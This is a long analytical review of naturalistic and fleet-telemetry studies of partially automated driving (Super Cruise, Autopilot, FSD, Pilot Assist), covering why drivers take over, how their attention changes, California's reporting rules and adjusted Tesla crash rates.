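Sensors record what drivers do much more reliably than why they do it. Yang and colleagues grouped takeovers by how the car moved in the next ten seconds. In 143 of 214 takeovers from Super Cruise and 324 of 525 from Autopilot, the driver neither braked nor steered much. With both systems, about two in five takeovers came less than a minute before the car reached a link road or left the highway. Route changes are probably a common reason for taking over, but on any commute some takeovers would come just before an exit by chance. Only a baseline of randomly sampled driving, like SHRP 2's, would show how far the actual share exceeds chance.

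Schwager and colleagues asked drivers directly. Seventeen Porsche employees commuted for a week with a Level 1 system that controlled speed using maps, traffic signs and ACC. They recorded a spoken explanation each time they intervened, which produced 3,335 interventions in 4,334 km. Averaged so that each driver counted equally, the reasons were:

| Reason | Share of interventions |
|---|---|
| Preference for a different speed, timing or distance | 53.7% |
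| Traffic the system could not handle by design | 27.7% |
| Wrong map, sign or sensor information | 12.3% |
| Unintentional, unknown or other | 6.0% |

More than half the interventions therefore happened while the system was working as intended. Not all of these were disengagements, because raising the set speed with a lever also counted as an intervention. Such adjustments on straight roads made up about a sixth of all interventions. The employees also drove mostly outside towns and off freeways, and were told to use the system as much as possible.

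Drivers who intervened more often per minute tended to be less satisfied with the system, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The correlation was −0.53 for interventions in situations the system was designed to handle and −0.32 for interventions in other situations. Schwager and colleagues suggest that drivers mind a system's limits less when they know about them, but 17 drivers are too few to show that the two correlations really differ.

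Nordhoff's interviews about Level 2 systems produced 35 categories of reasons for taking over. The most frequent were turns (186 mentions), objects and events on the road (149) and expected failure of the automation (138). Software counted the mentions by searching the transcripts for pairs of key terms close together, so the counts don't measure how often drivers took over for each reason. The software also missed some mentions. It found embarrassment only twice, although at least five respondents had to mention a reason for it to become a category.

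The interviews are more useful for finding reasons that sensors cannot record. Some drivers took over because a passenger was uncomfortable, because they worried about annoying the driver behind, or because the car's behavior embarrassed them. Some took over before they knew whether the car could handle the situation. Nordhoff recruited Tesla users through online communities, and 91% were men, so other owners may have different reasons.

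An earlier version of the analysis, *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023), treats the driver and the automation as equivalent agents that assess each other. This helps explain lockouts, but it can blur the distinction between driver-initiated and system-initiated disengagements. Both versions list sudden braking as a reason for system-initiated disengagement. In one account, a car braked from 80 to about 40 mph on a clear road, and the driver then avoided the system for a month. The braking explains why the driver stopped using the system, but it was not itself a disengagement.

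Researchers have also studied what happens just before a takeover. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset*, the MIT study of two Tesla drivers, reports that even small steering movements and speed changes cause Autopilot to disengage. But drivers end Autopilot by steering or braking, so the study's model may partly be detecting the takeover itself. During steady driving, speed and surrounding vehicles had little influence on the use of assistance.

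Wang, Li and colleagues tested this distinction with several prediction models. The models detected the start of a takeover mainly from the driver's own inputs. When the researchers removed those inputs and ended each recording before the driver acted, every model did little better than guessing. This may be because takeovers depend on things the recordings do not capture, such as where the driver intends to go.

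### What a low rate can mean

A low rate of disengagement can come from a good system, easy roads or a passive driver. Suppose there are $h$ situations per 1,000 assisted miles in which the driver ought to take over, the driver acts in a proportion $p$ of them, and there are $k$ takeovers for other reasons, such as exits. Leaving out disengagements that the system starts,

$$\text{disengagements per 1,000 miles} = h \times p + k$$

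An invented example shows how different conditions can produce the same rate:

| Conditions | $h$ | $p$ | $k$ | Disengagements | Situations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary system and roads, attentive driver | 20 | 100% | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| Better system | 5 | 100% | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Easier roads | 5 | 100% | 15 | 20 | 0 |
| Passive driver | 20 | 25% | 15 | 20 | 15 |

The last three rows have the same rate, but the passive driver misses 15 situations. To tell these rows apart, researchers need to know which roads people drove on and to examine stretches without disengagements.

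Comparing disengagement rates between systems can also mislead. The 2019 Autopilot study examined about one disengagement every six miles. Super Cruise's rate was one every 21 miles, but that figure leaves out every takeover the driver started, and Super Cruise works only on mapped highways.

### California's test-vehicle reports

For years, California required manufacturers with permits to test autonomous vehicles to report their disengagements annually, under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*. The rule did not apply to owners using partial automation on their own trips. Like L3Pilot's safety drivers, test drivers follow procedures instead of choosing how much driving to delegate.

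The definition was also narrower than the one in naturalistic studies. Under the California Code of Regulations, a deactivation counted only if the technology had failed or safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. A planned takeover for an exit, or a takeover to go slightly faster, would not count.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles nevertheless described the old rule as covering any deactivation, including precautionary and routine ones. It also complained that companies overreported events with no bearing on safety. This suggests that companies applied the definition differently, which makes rankings based on miles per disengagement unreliable even among test fleets.

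The department adopted new regulations on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. They replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures. A test driver's takeover now counts only if the driver is responding to a malfunction or degradation that prevents the system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The new reports should record faults better, but they exclude takeovers made only as a precaution.

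## Where drivers look and what their hands do as they get used to assistance

A takeover lasts a few seconds, but a driver may have supervised the system well or badly for half an hour before it. Cameras can record where the driver's eyes and hands are during that time but not what the driver is thinking about, so someone who stares ahead while worrying about work will still look attentive.

### Four ways to count glances

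Researchers mostly rely on four measures:

- the share of time off the road, which is the time spent looking elsewhere divided by all the time observed;
- the mean duration of a glance;
- the share of glances longer than two seconds;
- transitions, meaning how often the eyes move between regions and which region they move to.

Suppose two drivers each look away from the road for six seconds out of 30. One takes ten glances of 0.6 seconds, and the other takes two glances of three seconds.

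| Measure | Short glances | Long glances |
|---|---|---|
| Time off the road | 20% | 20% |
| Mean glance away | 0.6 s | 3 s |
| Glances away over two seconds | 0% | 100% |
| Transitions | 20 | 4 |

The share of time treats these drivers as equal, although at 65 mph each three-second glance lasts for about 87 metres of road.

How researchers clean the data also affects the results. In *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements*, Ebel, Berger and colleagues (2022) analysed eye tracking from Mercedes-Benz cars. They ignored glances shorter than 0.12 seconds and treated glances interrupted by blinks or brief losses of tracking as continuous. Otherwise, a blink would split one long glance into two short ones.

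A bigger difficulty is that the studies classify glances at mirrors differently. Russell and colleagues counted them as on-road, as did Mueller and colleagues. MIT's studies of Tesla owners appear to count them as off-road but related to driving. If a driver looks at a phone instead of the mirrors, the off-road share rises under the first definition and stays the same under the second.

### Just before and after Autopilot goes off

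*Driver-initiated Tesla Autopilot disengagements in naturalistic driving* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2020) compared drivers' behaviour before and after they switched Autopilot off. Off-road glances fell from 36% with Autopilot on to 24% afterwards. In 33% of the events, the driver had no hand on the wheel before switching it off.

The comparison is strong in one respect, because each driver is on the same road in the same weather a few seconds apart. But the seconds after a takeover are not typical of manual driving. A driver who has just taken over to reach an exit has a reason to watch the road, so the 24% may be lower than that driver's usual figure for manual driving.

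*Visual attention and steering wheel control* (2021) covers 16 Tesla owners in free-flowing highway traffic, including the moments when they switched Autopilot on and the steady driving in between. Immediately after they switched it on, glances downwards and at the center stack rose above 18%, and hands-free driving increased by 32%. This comparison may also exaggerate Autopilot's effect, since some drivers probably switch it on because they want to do something else.

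The vigilance decrement builds up over a long watch, so it cannot explain an immediate change. These drivers seem to have shifted their attention as soon as the car took over the steering.

### A model built from 290 disengagements

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando, Gershon and colleagues, 2021) uses data from 290 Autopilot disengagements to build a statistical model that can generate realistic sequences of glances. Drivers initiated all of the disengagements, and all were non-critical.

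To simulate a driver, a researcher starts with the eyes on one region, then repeatedly uses the model's transition part to pick the next region and its duration part to pick how long the eyes stay there. The probabilities depend on whether Autopilot is on.

Both parts are Bayesian mixed models. A mixed model estimates a general pattern and how each driver departs from it, so that one person with many disengagements is not treated as many people. A Bayesian model produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, with probabilities attached, which is useful when some kinds of glance are rare.

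With Autopilot on, drivers' off-road glances were longer and less often directed at places that help with driving. Most often drivers looked down or at the center stack, and 22% of those glances lasted more than two seconds. ScienceAlert gives the figure with Autopilot off as 4%. Ebel and colleagues, who compared their own results with the model, put the increase in mean off-road glance duration at 0.3 seconds.

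Glances at the road hardly changed in length, so drivers did not make up for looking away longer by looking ahead longer. If the eyes simply alternate between the road and elsewhere, then

$$\text{share of time off the road} = \frac{d_{\text{away}}}{d_{\text{away}} + d_{\text{road}}}$$

where $d$ is the mean duration of each kind of glance. Suppose a driver looks at the road for three seconds at a time and away for 0.9. The share is 23%. If the glances away lengthen to 1.2 seconds, it rises to 29%, and the driver would have to look at the road for four seconds at a time to bring it back to 23%.

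ScienceAlert attributes the finding to almost 500,000 miles of data, roughly the size of the whole MIT collection at the time, but the model was built from short windows around 290 takeovers. It describes those windows well but, like the "functional vigilance" result of 2019, provides little evidence about how drivers behave in the middle of a long, dull stretch of highway.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

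Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) studied how behaviour changed with experience among the ten people who drove MIT's Volvo S90s before either software update. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, they defined "disengagement" as handling electronics or taking both hands off the wheel. Both became more likely as drivers gained experience with Pilot Assist. With ACC alone, drivers did these things about as often as in manual driving, or less.

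The published figures need some care. IIHS announced the results in 2020, then found errors in the coding of the Volvo video. The team recoded all of it and dropped the Range Rover drivers from the analysis, because nobody had checked their video in the same way. The correction made the effects larger:

| Claim about drivers using Pilot Assist after a month | Original | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of disengagement, compared with the start | More than 2 times as likely | More than 3 times |
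| Both hands off the wheel | More than 12 times as likely | 17 times |

IIHS's correction notice describes the figure of 17 as a comparison with the start of the study. In the later reanalysis by Reagan and colleagues, an odds ratio of 17.4 compares Pilot Assist with manual driving in the last two weeks. The odds ratio for Pilot Assist in the last two weeks compared with the first two is 9.6.

Both ratios are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 17.4 runs from 3.4 to 88. In the last two weeks, the ten drivers used Pilot Assist for about an hour in total and had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, or less than four minutes. Hands-off episodes averaged 11 seconds, so there were about 20 of them, and one or two drivers could have been responsible for most.

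The reanalysis added the 19 people who drove the same cars after the updates. It appeared in final form as Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025), in *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*. Annotators recorded tasks that need the eyes and a hand, such as using a phone, operating the car's screen, eating or grooming. The table shows the share of time these tasks took up:

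| Volvo group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Between the updates | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| After both updates | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

In the two earlier groups, drivers did more non-driving tasks as they got used to Pilot Assist. Some of the increase may come from getting used to the car itself, which the manual-driving columns help to measure. Before the updates, these tasks rose by 13.1 percentage points with Pilot Assist and 4.7 in manual driving, so about 8 points are specific to Pilot Assist. Between the updates, the Pilot Assist-specific rise is about 20 points. After both updates, it is slightly below zero, because those drivers were already doing other tasks about a third of the time in their first fortnight.

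The 20-point figure comes from very little driving, because the drivers between the updates used Pilot Assist for only about 36 minutes in their last two weeks. Nearly all of their extra activity was eating, grooming and similar tasks. They used phones and the car's controls less than before, and almost never took both hands off the wheel. Before the updates, by contrast, the share of time drivers handled phones with Pilot Assist on rose from 1.3% to 6.3%.

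The group that drove after both updates provides the most data, with about 26 hours of Pilot Assist. These drivers may have been so active from the start because they were trained differently or were more willing to use the system. In their first two weeks, the odds of a visual-manual task were 2.25 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving. By the last two weeks, the ratio had fallen to 1.34 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the drivers were also doing more of these tasks while driving manually.

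### What drivers learn from reminders

Mueller and colleagues' study of 14 first-time Autopilot users shows more clearly what people learn. Their cars had a driver-facing camera, but Autopilot did not yet use it to monitor attention and relied on the turning force drivers applied to the steering wheel.

A reminder stayed silent for up to 15 seconds, with only a message and a flashing blue light on the center screen, before it escalated. Drivers ended 98% of reminders at the silent stage. Over the month, silent reminders became more common and escalated ones rarer:

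| Reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent only | 262 | 284 | 328 | 331 |
| Escalated | 4.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.5 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned the timing of the reminder sequence and used it to find "windows of opportunity" for other activities. The hand data support this. Drivers had a hand on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders in week 1, but only 43% in week 4. After a reminder ended, drivers who let go again did so about a second sooner in week 4 than in week 1.

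Silent reminders to hold the wheel became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back in both week 1 and week 4. This only partly supports the claim that drivers learned to respond faster. Drivers could also end a reminder without gripping the wheel. In 14% of cases they turned a scroll button on the wheel, and in 3% they nudged the wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

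Around silent reminders, off-road glances rose by nine percentage points between the first and last weeks, while glances at the center screen fell by eight, so the time spent looking at the road must have stayed nearly the same. Drivers mostly looked less at the screen, which shows speed and Autopilot's status as well as music, and more at places such as their laps. Time spent on activities unrelated to driving also rose by nine points.

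The reminders took drivers' eyes off the road. Drivers looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent reminder, 56% during it and 74% afterwards. The average reminder lasted three seconds, so drivers spent about 0.6 seconds less watching the road during it. A message closer to the driver's line of sight might draw their eyes away for less time.

All these figures cover only each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. The researchers did not examine whole trips, so they could not tell whether people became less attentive overall. Glance data were missing for about a third of the silent reminders, often because of darkness or sunglasses.

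Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to four, two and one over the next three weeks. Most of them involved the same driver, so the drop is mainly evidence that this driver improved. Three of the four people who were locked out tried to turn Autopilot back on during the same trip, two of them two seconds later. They may not have seen or understood the notice.

### One day a week without automation

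The drivers in all these studies decided when to use assistance, so the miles they drove manually were probably harder. In *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, researchers at the University of Utah and a private firm tried to deal with this. Each week, they randomly picked a day when the participant had to commute without automation. They then coded that day and one ordinary day with similar weather.

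The 30 participants had never used Level 2 automation before. On ordinary days they had it on for 124 of 161 coded hours, or 77%, although individuals ranged from 25% to 99%. They had been instructed to use it, which probably raised this share. The share stayed much the same throughout the study, but warnings to hold the wheel or look at the road became more frequent, as they did for Mueller's drivers.

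The team covered the status icons on the monitor with painter's tape so that annotators wouldn't expect more distraction when automation was on. The annotators coded everything else first, then removed the tape and recorded the automation's state.

The results depended on which manual driving the researchers used for comparison:

| Behaviour with automation on | Compared with manual driving by choice | Compared with the day without automation |
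|---|---|---|
| Signs of fatigue | More | No clear difference |
| Texting | More | No clear difference |
| All secondary tasks together | More | No clear difference |
| Listening to the radio | More | More |

A simple example shows how a driver's choices could produce this pattern even if automation had no effect at all. Suppose a driver spends 20% of the time on other tasks when the road is easy and 5% when it is hard, with or without automation, and switches automation on for exactly the 77% of the commute that is easy. Tasks take up 20% of the automated time and 5% of the time driven manually by choice. On the day without automation they take up

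$$0.77 \times 20\% + 0.23 \times 5\% \approx 17\%$$

Automation looks four times as distracting when compared with driving that people chose to do manually, but the gap is only three points when the comparison is with the control day. Even that gap is spurious, because it comes from comparing the easy part of the ordinary day with the whole control day. A better test would compare both whole days, including the manual parts of the ordinary one.

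This remaining bias should make automation look worse, so the lack of a clear difference is decent evidence against a large increase in texting or other tasks. A moderate increase is still possible, because texting and total tasks were, on average, highest with automation on, and 30 drivers may be too few to confirm a difference of that size.

The team also recorded what drivers did rather than where they looked. If someone sent the same number of messages with automation on but looked at the phone longer each time, most of the change would not appear in a count of tasks.

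### Which explanations hold up

Other studies, like the Utah one, have found little added distraction. In 2018, Russell and colleagues found no significant increase in activities other than driving. *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving. Several explanations could reconcile these results with the MIT findings.

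Road difficulty explains part of the disagreement, as the Utah control day shows. Morando, in *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation*, also reports that drivers' glances depended closely on whether they were following another car and on how light it was. But road difficulty does not seem to explain the longer glances. Ebel and colleagues examined 10,139 sequences in which people driving Mercedes-Benz test cars used the touchscreen, 714 of them with ACC and lane centering on. Mean glances at the screen were 20% longer than in manual driving, and on straight roads the increase appeared at every speed:

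| Speed on straight roads | Longer glances with ACC and lane centering |
|---|---|
| Up to 50 km/h | 17% |
| 50 to 100 km/h | 26% |
| Above 100 km/h | 17% |

In the researchers' model, a typical glance lengthened from about 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. They also report that the odds of at least one glance over two seconds were 3.6 times as high. Odds grow faster than probabilities, and on a typical trip the modeled probability roughly doubles, from about 28% in manual driving to 59% with both systems on. The model for this result did not adjust for the length of the tap sequences, and longer sequences have more chances to include a long glance.

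The Mercedes drivers were company employees with special licences for prototypes. Privacy rules prevented the team from telling one driver from another, so the team could not check whether a few heavy users of assistance also tended to look at screens for longer. Traffic is another possible cause, and speed and road shape reflect it only partly.

Some results fit a novelty effect well. The earlier Volvo drivers were cautious at first, and the Utah drivers hardly texted in their first week. However, the Utah drivers used their smartphones more from week to week regardless of automation, so some of what looks like growing trust in a system may be growing comfort with a borrowed car or with the cameras. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two.

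Recent work gives only weak support for a steady decline in attention. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (2026), 22 people repeated a partially automated drive five times. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time in each drive. Individual glances away tended to lengthen over the first four drives, but in the fifth they were about as long as in the second. Five drives are too few to show how attention changes over a year of commuting.

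Drivers may watch a system more closely when it often makes mistakes. In *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Tesla users described growing complacent with Autopilot, in one case going 44 miles without looking up, but there was no such evidence for the newer FSD Beta. However, interviews can't establish how often people looked away, and FSD Beta also worked on city streets, which demand more attention anyway.

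*Driver Behavior While Operating Partially Automated Systems* (Shutko, Osafo-Yeboah and colleagues, 2018) found two kinds of Autopilot user: people who mostly kept their hands on the wheel and people who mostly did not. Where they looked was unrelated to where their hands were. If that is generally true, force on the wheel is a poor measure of how well a driver is supervising the car.

Cadillac's Super Cruise instead uses a camera to check where the driver is looking, which Yang and colleagues consider harder to get around. In the study by Gershon and colleagues, 80% of drivers' glances just before Super Cruise disengaged were at the road. The equivalent figure before drivers switched off Autopilot was 64%. The difference is in the direction we would expect if camera monitoring works, but the studies involved different drivers and different kinds of disengagement, and may have classified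 mirror checks differently.

The Utah study can't be used to answer this question because only one of its 30 participants drove the Cadillac. A much better test would have each driver use the same car with camera monitoring on for some weeks and off for others.

The evidence that drivers take longer glances away from the road with assistance is stronger than the evidence that they do secondary tasks more often. An exception on glance length is Morando, Victor and Dozza's study of Swedish drivers, whose glances away during secondary tasks were hardly longer with assistance, possibly because their cars did not steer continuously.

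### Longer glances and crash risk

Researchers use two seconds as a threshold because longer glances away from the road are associated with a higher risk of crashing. That evidence comes from manual driving. A driver who looks down for three seconds while steering may drift out of the lane or miss brake lights ahead, but partial automation handles many such situations.

Whether the driver is safer overall depends on two quantities. Let $r$ be the number of dangerous situations that still need the driver with assistance on, as a fraction of those in manual driving. Let $g$ be how many times more likely the driver is to miss one of them. Then

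$$\text{risk relative to manual driving} = r \times g$$

If assistance deals with three quarters of the dangerous situations, $r$ is 0.25, and the driver could be up to four times as likely to miss the rest before assisted driving became riskier than manual driving. If it deals with only a fifth, the limit is 1.25 times. The formula leaves out new dangers the system creates, such as braking for no reason, and treats all missed situations as equally serious.

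None of the glance studies measured $r$ or $g$. A fivefold rise in the share of long glances, as from 4% to 22%, does not mean $g$ is five, because drivers may save long glances for empty roads. Reagan and colleagues think a secondary task should be safer with assistance than without it, other things being equal, but say nobody has demonstrated this. They also cite an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which drivers busy with another task did not recover from an unexpected failure, even though the researchers had told them to watch for one.

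Crash investigations cannot settle the matter either. In 2020, IIHS noted that investigators had identified driver disengagement as a major factor in every fatal partial-automation crash it had seen them examine. But that finding, like the mirror checks in the early event studies, has to be compared with uneventful driving. IIHS also reported that neither field tests nor insurance claims had shown that lane centering adds to the safety benefits ACC may have.

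## Manufacturers' fleet data against independent studies, 2016 to 2026

Researchers who use cameras to study assisted driving have rarely equipped more than a few dozen cars. Manufacturers can collect data from thousands or millions of customers' cars over the mobile network. This fleet telemetry usually contains no video of the driver, and the manufacturer largely decides which data outsiders see.

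### What a car sends its maker

LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues used OnStar, General Motors' connected-car service, to study Super Cruise in customers' Cadillacs (*Field Study of the Level 2 Super Cruise Using Telematics Data*). The cars sent every change in the system's state, harder braking events and a GPS trace of each trip. The researchers combined the traces with maps, weather reports and census boundaries to work out whether a car was on a motorway, in rain or in a city.

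The researchers had no video, sound, distances to nearby vehicles or information about who was driving. In six cases, a car stopped itself in its lane because it had not detected the driver taking over. Two of those cars had been travelling at more than 60 mph in the minute before. The driver may have fallen asleep, steered without the car detecting it, or deliberately waited to see what the system would do. The researchers couldn't tell which, but a few seconds of cabin video would probably have shown them.

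Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of tables supporting its application for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, includes telemetry on emergency braking, hard cornering, horn use and warnings from the cabin camera. The car had warned the driver in the seven seconds before 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD. Tesla takes this as evidence of high attentiveness, but the absence of a warning shows only that the driver stayed within the system's limits, which may be lenient.

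University of Michigan researchers led the Super Cruise study, with GM co-authors and some NHTSA funding, and reported mileage, methods and several unflattering details. Tesla, by contrast, mostly publishes its own summaries. In December 2026 it announced that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, could not establish whether the total included supervised driving or testing.

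### Super Cruise in customers' cars

The first GM study ran from February 2020 to April 2021, so the pandemic's effect on commuting may have influenced its results. LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues then studied newer cars in *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*. These cars had a version of Super Cruise that could change lanes on request and also worked on some divided roads with junctions.

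| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,642 (2018–19 models) | 5,829 (2021 models) |
| Length | 14 months | 10 months |
| Cars that used Super Cruise at least once | 72% | 72% |
| Separate engagements | 304,376 | 422,459 |
| Miles with Super Cruise on | 1.7 million | 2.8 million |
| Engagements with an attention reminder | 47% | 49% |

The abstract of the first paper gives 57% for attention reminders, but the body gives 47% and uses 57% for engagements in which the driver briefly overrode the steering. The paper also states that the median car covered 8,178 miles with Super Cruise on, which cannot be right because the total averages about 650 miles per car. The 8,178 miles is probably the median for all driving.

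Assuming every car was in its study throughout, use per car was almost the same in the two studies, at about 47 and 48 miles a month. The larger road network and the lane-change feature did not lead to an obvious jump in use, though the studies covered different cars and periods. The team has scheduled a third study of 10,000 cars from the 2025 model year, which can also use Super Cruise on undivided roads.

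### Reconciling 18% and 45%

The first study produced two published shares. Drivers had Super Cruise on for 18% of the distance they drove on compatible motorways, and for 45% of the distance when the system was ready to engage. The cars drove about 24 million miles in all, which gives a third share:

| Miles counted | Share with Super Cruise on |
|---|---|
| All miles | 7% |
| Compatible motorways | 18% |
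| Compatible motorways, system ready | 45% |

The last two figures agree if the system was ready for 40% of motorway distance:

$$40\% \times 45\% = 18\%$$

The 45% overstates how often drivers chose Super Cruise when they could have had it, because the system counted as ready only if it could detect the lane lines, the car was centred in its lane, and the driver had switched on ACC. The denominator therefore leaves out miles driven without ACC, even on motorways where Super Cruise would have worked. The 18% understates the share because it includes miles on which the car couldn't detect the lane lines. The true share of eligible miles would lie between the two. LeBlanc, Kiefer and colleagues (2022), in *Large-Scale Telematics-Based L2 Super Cruise Field Evaluation*, group the miles without ACC with the other miles when the system was not ready, so their figures cannot narrow the range.

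Averages also don't show how widely use varied between cars. Among cars whose drivers used Super Cruise at all, 46% had it on for at most a tenth of their motorway distance, 14% for more than half, and only 2% for more than three quarters.

### What a median of 2.6 minutes means

Half of the engagements in the first study lasted less than 2.6 minutes. The mean was 5.1 minutes, because a minority of long engagements accounted for much of the driving. LeBlanc and colleagues take the short median as a sign that people used the system selectively.

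Drivers often switched Super Cruise back on quickly. On trips with several engagements, the median gap between them was 49 seconds. If a driver uses Super Cruise for a total of half an hour and it drops out nine times for 49 seconds each, the telemetry will show ten engagements averaging three minutes, even though the driver wanted assistance the whole way. The length of an engagement is therefore a poor measure of how long people want to delegate driving. Researchers could join engagements separated by less than two minutes, for example, and report both the joined and the original figures.

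The system asked drivers to take over about once every 8.8 minutes. The researchers could classify 137,548 of these requests:

| What led to the request | Share |
|---|---|
| System limit, such as missing lane lines or the end of the mapped road | 58% |
| An earlier attention reminder | 24% |
| Driver already steering, for example onto an exit | 12% |
| Driver switched off Super Cruise without taking the wheel | 4% |
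| System fault | 2% |

Even the 24% is an imperfect measure of inattention, because the car also issued reminders when its camera lost track of the driver's face. Lockouts were clearly common in the GM fleet: in about a third of the cars that used Super Cruise, the system locked the driver out for the rest of a trip at least once. It was hard to tell whether Autopilot lockouts were common in Mueller and colleagues' separate study of 14 people who borrowed Tesla Model 3s, because one driver accounted for most of them.

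### Why 14 volunteers used it so much more

The 14 people who borrowed a Super Cruise Cadillac from MIT used the system much more than GM's customers did. Goodall (2023), in *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data*, reconstructed their mileage from published percentages:

| | MIT volunteers | GM fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway share of all miles | 62% | About 40% |
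| Super Cruise share of motorway miles | 40% | 18% |
| Super Cruise share of all miles | 25% | 7% |

The 40% is lower than the "almost half" of highway driving that Gershon and colleagues reported for the same people. On Goodall's figures, the volunteers' share of all miles was about 3.5 times the fleet's, and several differences contributed:

- MIT recruited highway commuters, so more of their miles were on roads where Super Cruise worked. This accounts for a factor of about 1.6.
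- More than a quarter of GM's cars never used the system, whereas MIT taught every volunteer how to use it. If the unused cars did as much motorway driving as the others, leaving them out would raise the fleet's motorway share from 18% to 25%, a factor of 1.4.
- A factor of about 1.6 remains between the fleet's 25% and the volunteers' 40%.

Training, free tolls and novelty could all have contributed to the remaining gap. The volunteers had the car for about a month, while many GM customers had probably owned theirs for a year or more. Chance may matter just as much, because with only 14 drivers and the spread assumed earlier, the margin of error is about 14 points. Similar volunteers could plausibly average as little as 26%.

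Neither study can isolate the effect of novelty on how much drivers use the system, but GM could do so with its telemetry. It could track the system's use in each car week by week from the day of delivery, without recruiting volunteers.

### Estimating Tesla's share from outside

Tesla has published mileage totals for years without the denominators needed to turn them into shares. Fridman, in *Tesla Vehicle Deliveries and Autopilot Mileage Statistics*, tried to supply one. He estimated how many cars with Autopilot hardware were on the road each day, added up the days since launch, and divided Tesla's latest Autopilot mileage by the total. He compared the result with average daily driving:

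| Date of estimate | Autopilot miles per car per day | All miles per car per day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | 7.91 | 31.76 | 24.9% |
| December 2018 | 4.69 | 32.29 | 14.5% |

The fall in Autopilot's share of driving from 24.9% to 14.5% could have happened even if drivers who had it used it as much as before. The calculation includes every car with the hardware, but owners had to pay thousands of dollars to enable Autopilot, and Fridman thought buyers of the cheaper Model 3 were less likely to do so. In that case, a drop of about 42% in the proportion of cars with Autopilot enabled would account for the whole fall. Counting cars without it enabled may also help explain why the share was higher among MIT's Tesla owners, at 34.8%.

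The same ambiguity affects estimates for FSD. Teslarati gives 4.25 billion FSD miles for 2025, up from 2.25 billion in 2024. Tesla puts manual driving by its American customers at more than 30 billion miles a year. Together these suggest a share of at most

$$\frac{4.25}{30 + 4.25} \approx 12\%$$

The true figure should be lower, because the denominator leaves out Autopilot miles and manual driving in other countries.

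People who pay for FSD evidently use it for a much larger share of their driving than the fleet average. There were nearly 1.1 million of them at the end of 2025, according to *Tesla Customers Drive Over 8B Miles With FSD* (Ashraf, 2026). Teslarati reports a billion FSD miles in the first 50 days of 2026, or 20 million a day, which is about 18 miles a day per paying customer. If these customers drive 32 miles a day, as Fridman estimates, they use FSD for a little over half of their miles. New customers joined during those weeks and trial users may have added miles, so about half is a safer estimate.

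Tesla's FSD had passed 10 billion miles by 4 May 2026, and its daily mileage had roughly doubled since the start of the year, according to 每日新闻摘录 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD行驶里程破百亿英里,达到马斯克无监督自动驾驶所需数据里程碑*. By November, Tesla's total had passed 27.5 billion km (about 17 billion miles), according to 热点聚焦 (2026), in *特斯拉：截至2026年11月，特斯拉辅助驾驶已陪伴全球车主行驶超275亿公里。*. That report uses a general term for assisted driving, so the figure may include more than FSD.

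Other manufacturers tend to advertise where their systems work. St. John and Householder (2026), in *From 'hands-free' to 'eyes-off'*, report that Ford's BlueCruise covers more than 130,000 miles of North American roads and give a figure of 630,000 for Super Cruise, apparently also in miles. Neither number measures how much people use the systems. A larger network can lower the share of compatible miles driven with the system on, if drivers prefer to steer for themselves on the added roads.

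### Adjusting Tesla's crash rates

From 2018, Tesla published quarterly figures for the average distance between crashes, with and without Autopilot. It did not publish the number of crashes or miles behind them. Teslas using Autopilot had on average 43% fewer crashes per mile than Teslas driven manually with active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But people used Autopilot mostly on fast roads, which have fewer crashes per mile with or without it.

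Goodall estimated how much of the gap was due to road type. In MIT's recordings, 93% of Autopilot miles but 30% of manual miles were on roads with speed limits of at least 55 mph, which he treated as freeways. In SHRP 2, crashes about as severe as those Tesla counts were 2.01 times as frequent per mile off freeways as on them.

For the first quarter of 2021, Tesla's figures work out at 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. If the rate on freeways was $f$, then

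$$0.93f + 0.07 \times 2.01f = 23.9 \quad\Rightarrow\quad f \approx 22.3$$

The rate off freeways would be 2.01 times as high, or 44.9. Goodall then calculated what the overall rate would be with SHRP 2's mix of roads, in which 28% of miles were on freeways:

$$0.28 \times 22.3 + 0.72 \times 44.9 \approx 38.6$$

The same steps raise the manual rate only from 48.8 to 49.5, because the manual miles already had a similar mix. Autopilot's advantage in that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Over all eleven quarters, the advantage falls from 43% to 10%, and the adjusted Autopilot rate is higher than the manual one in two of them.

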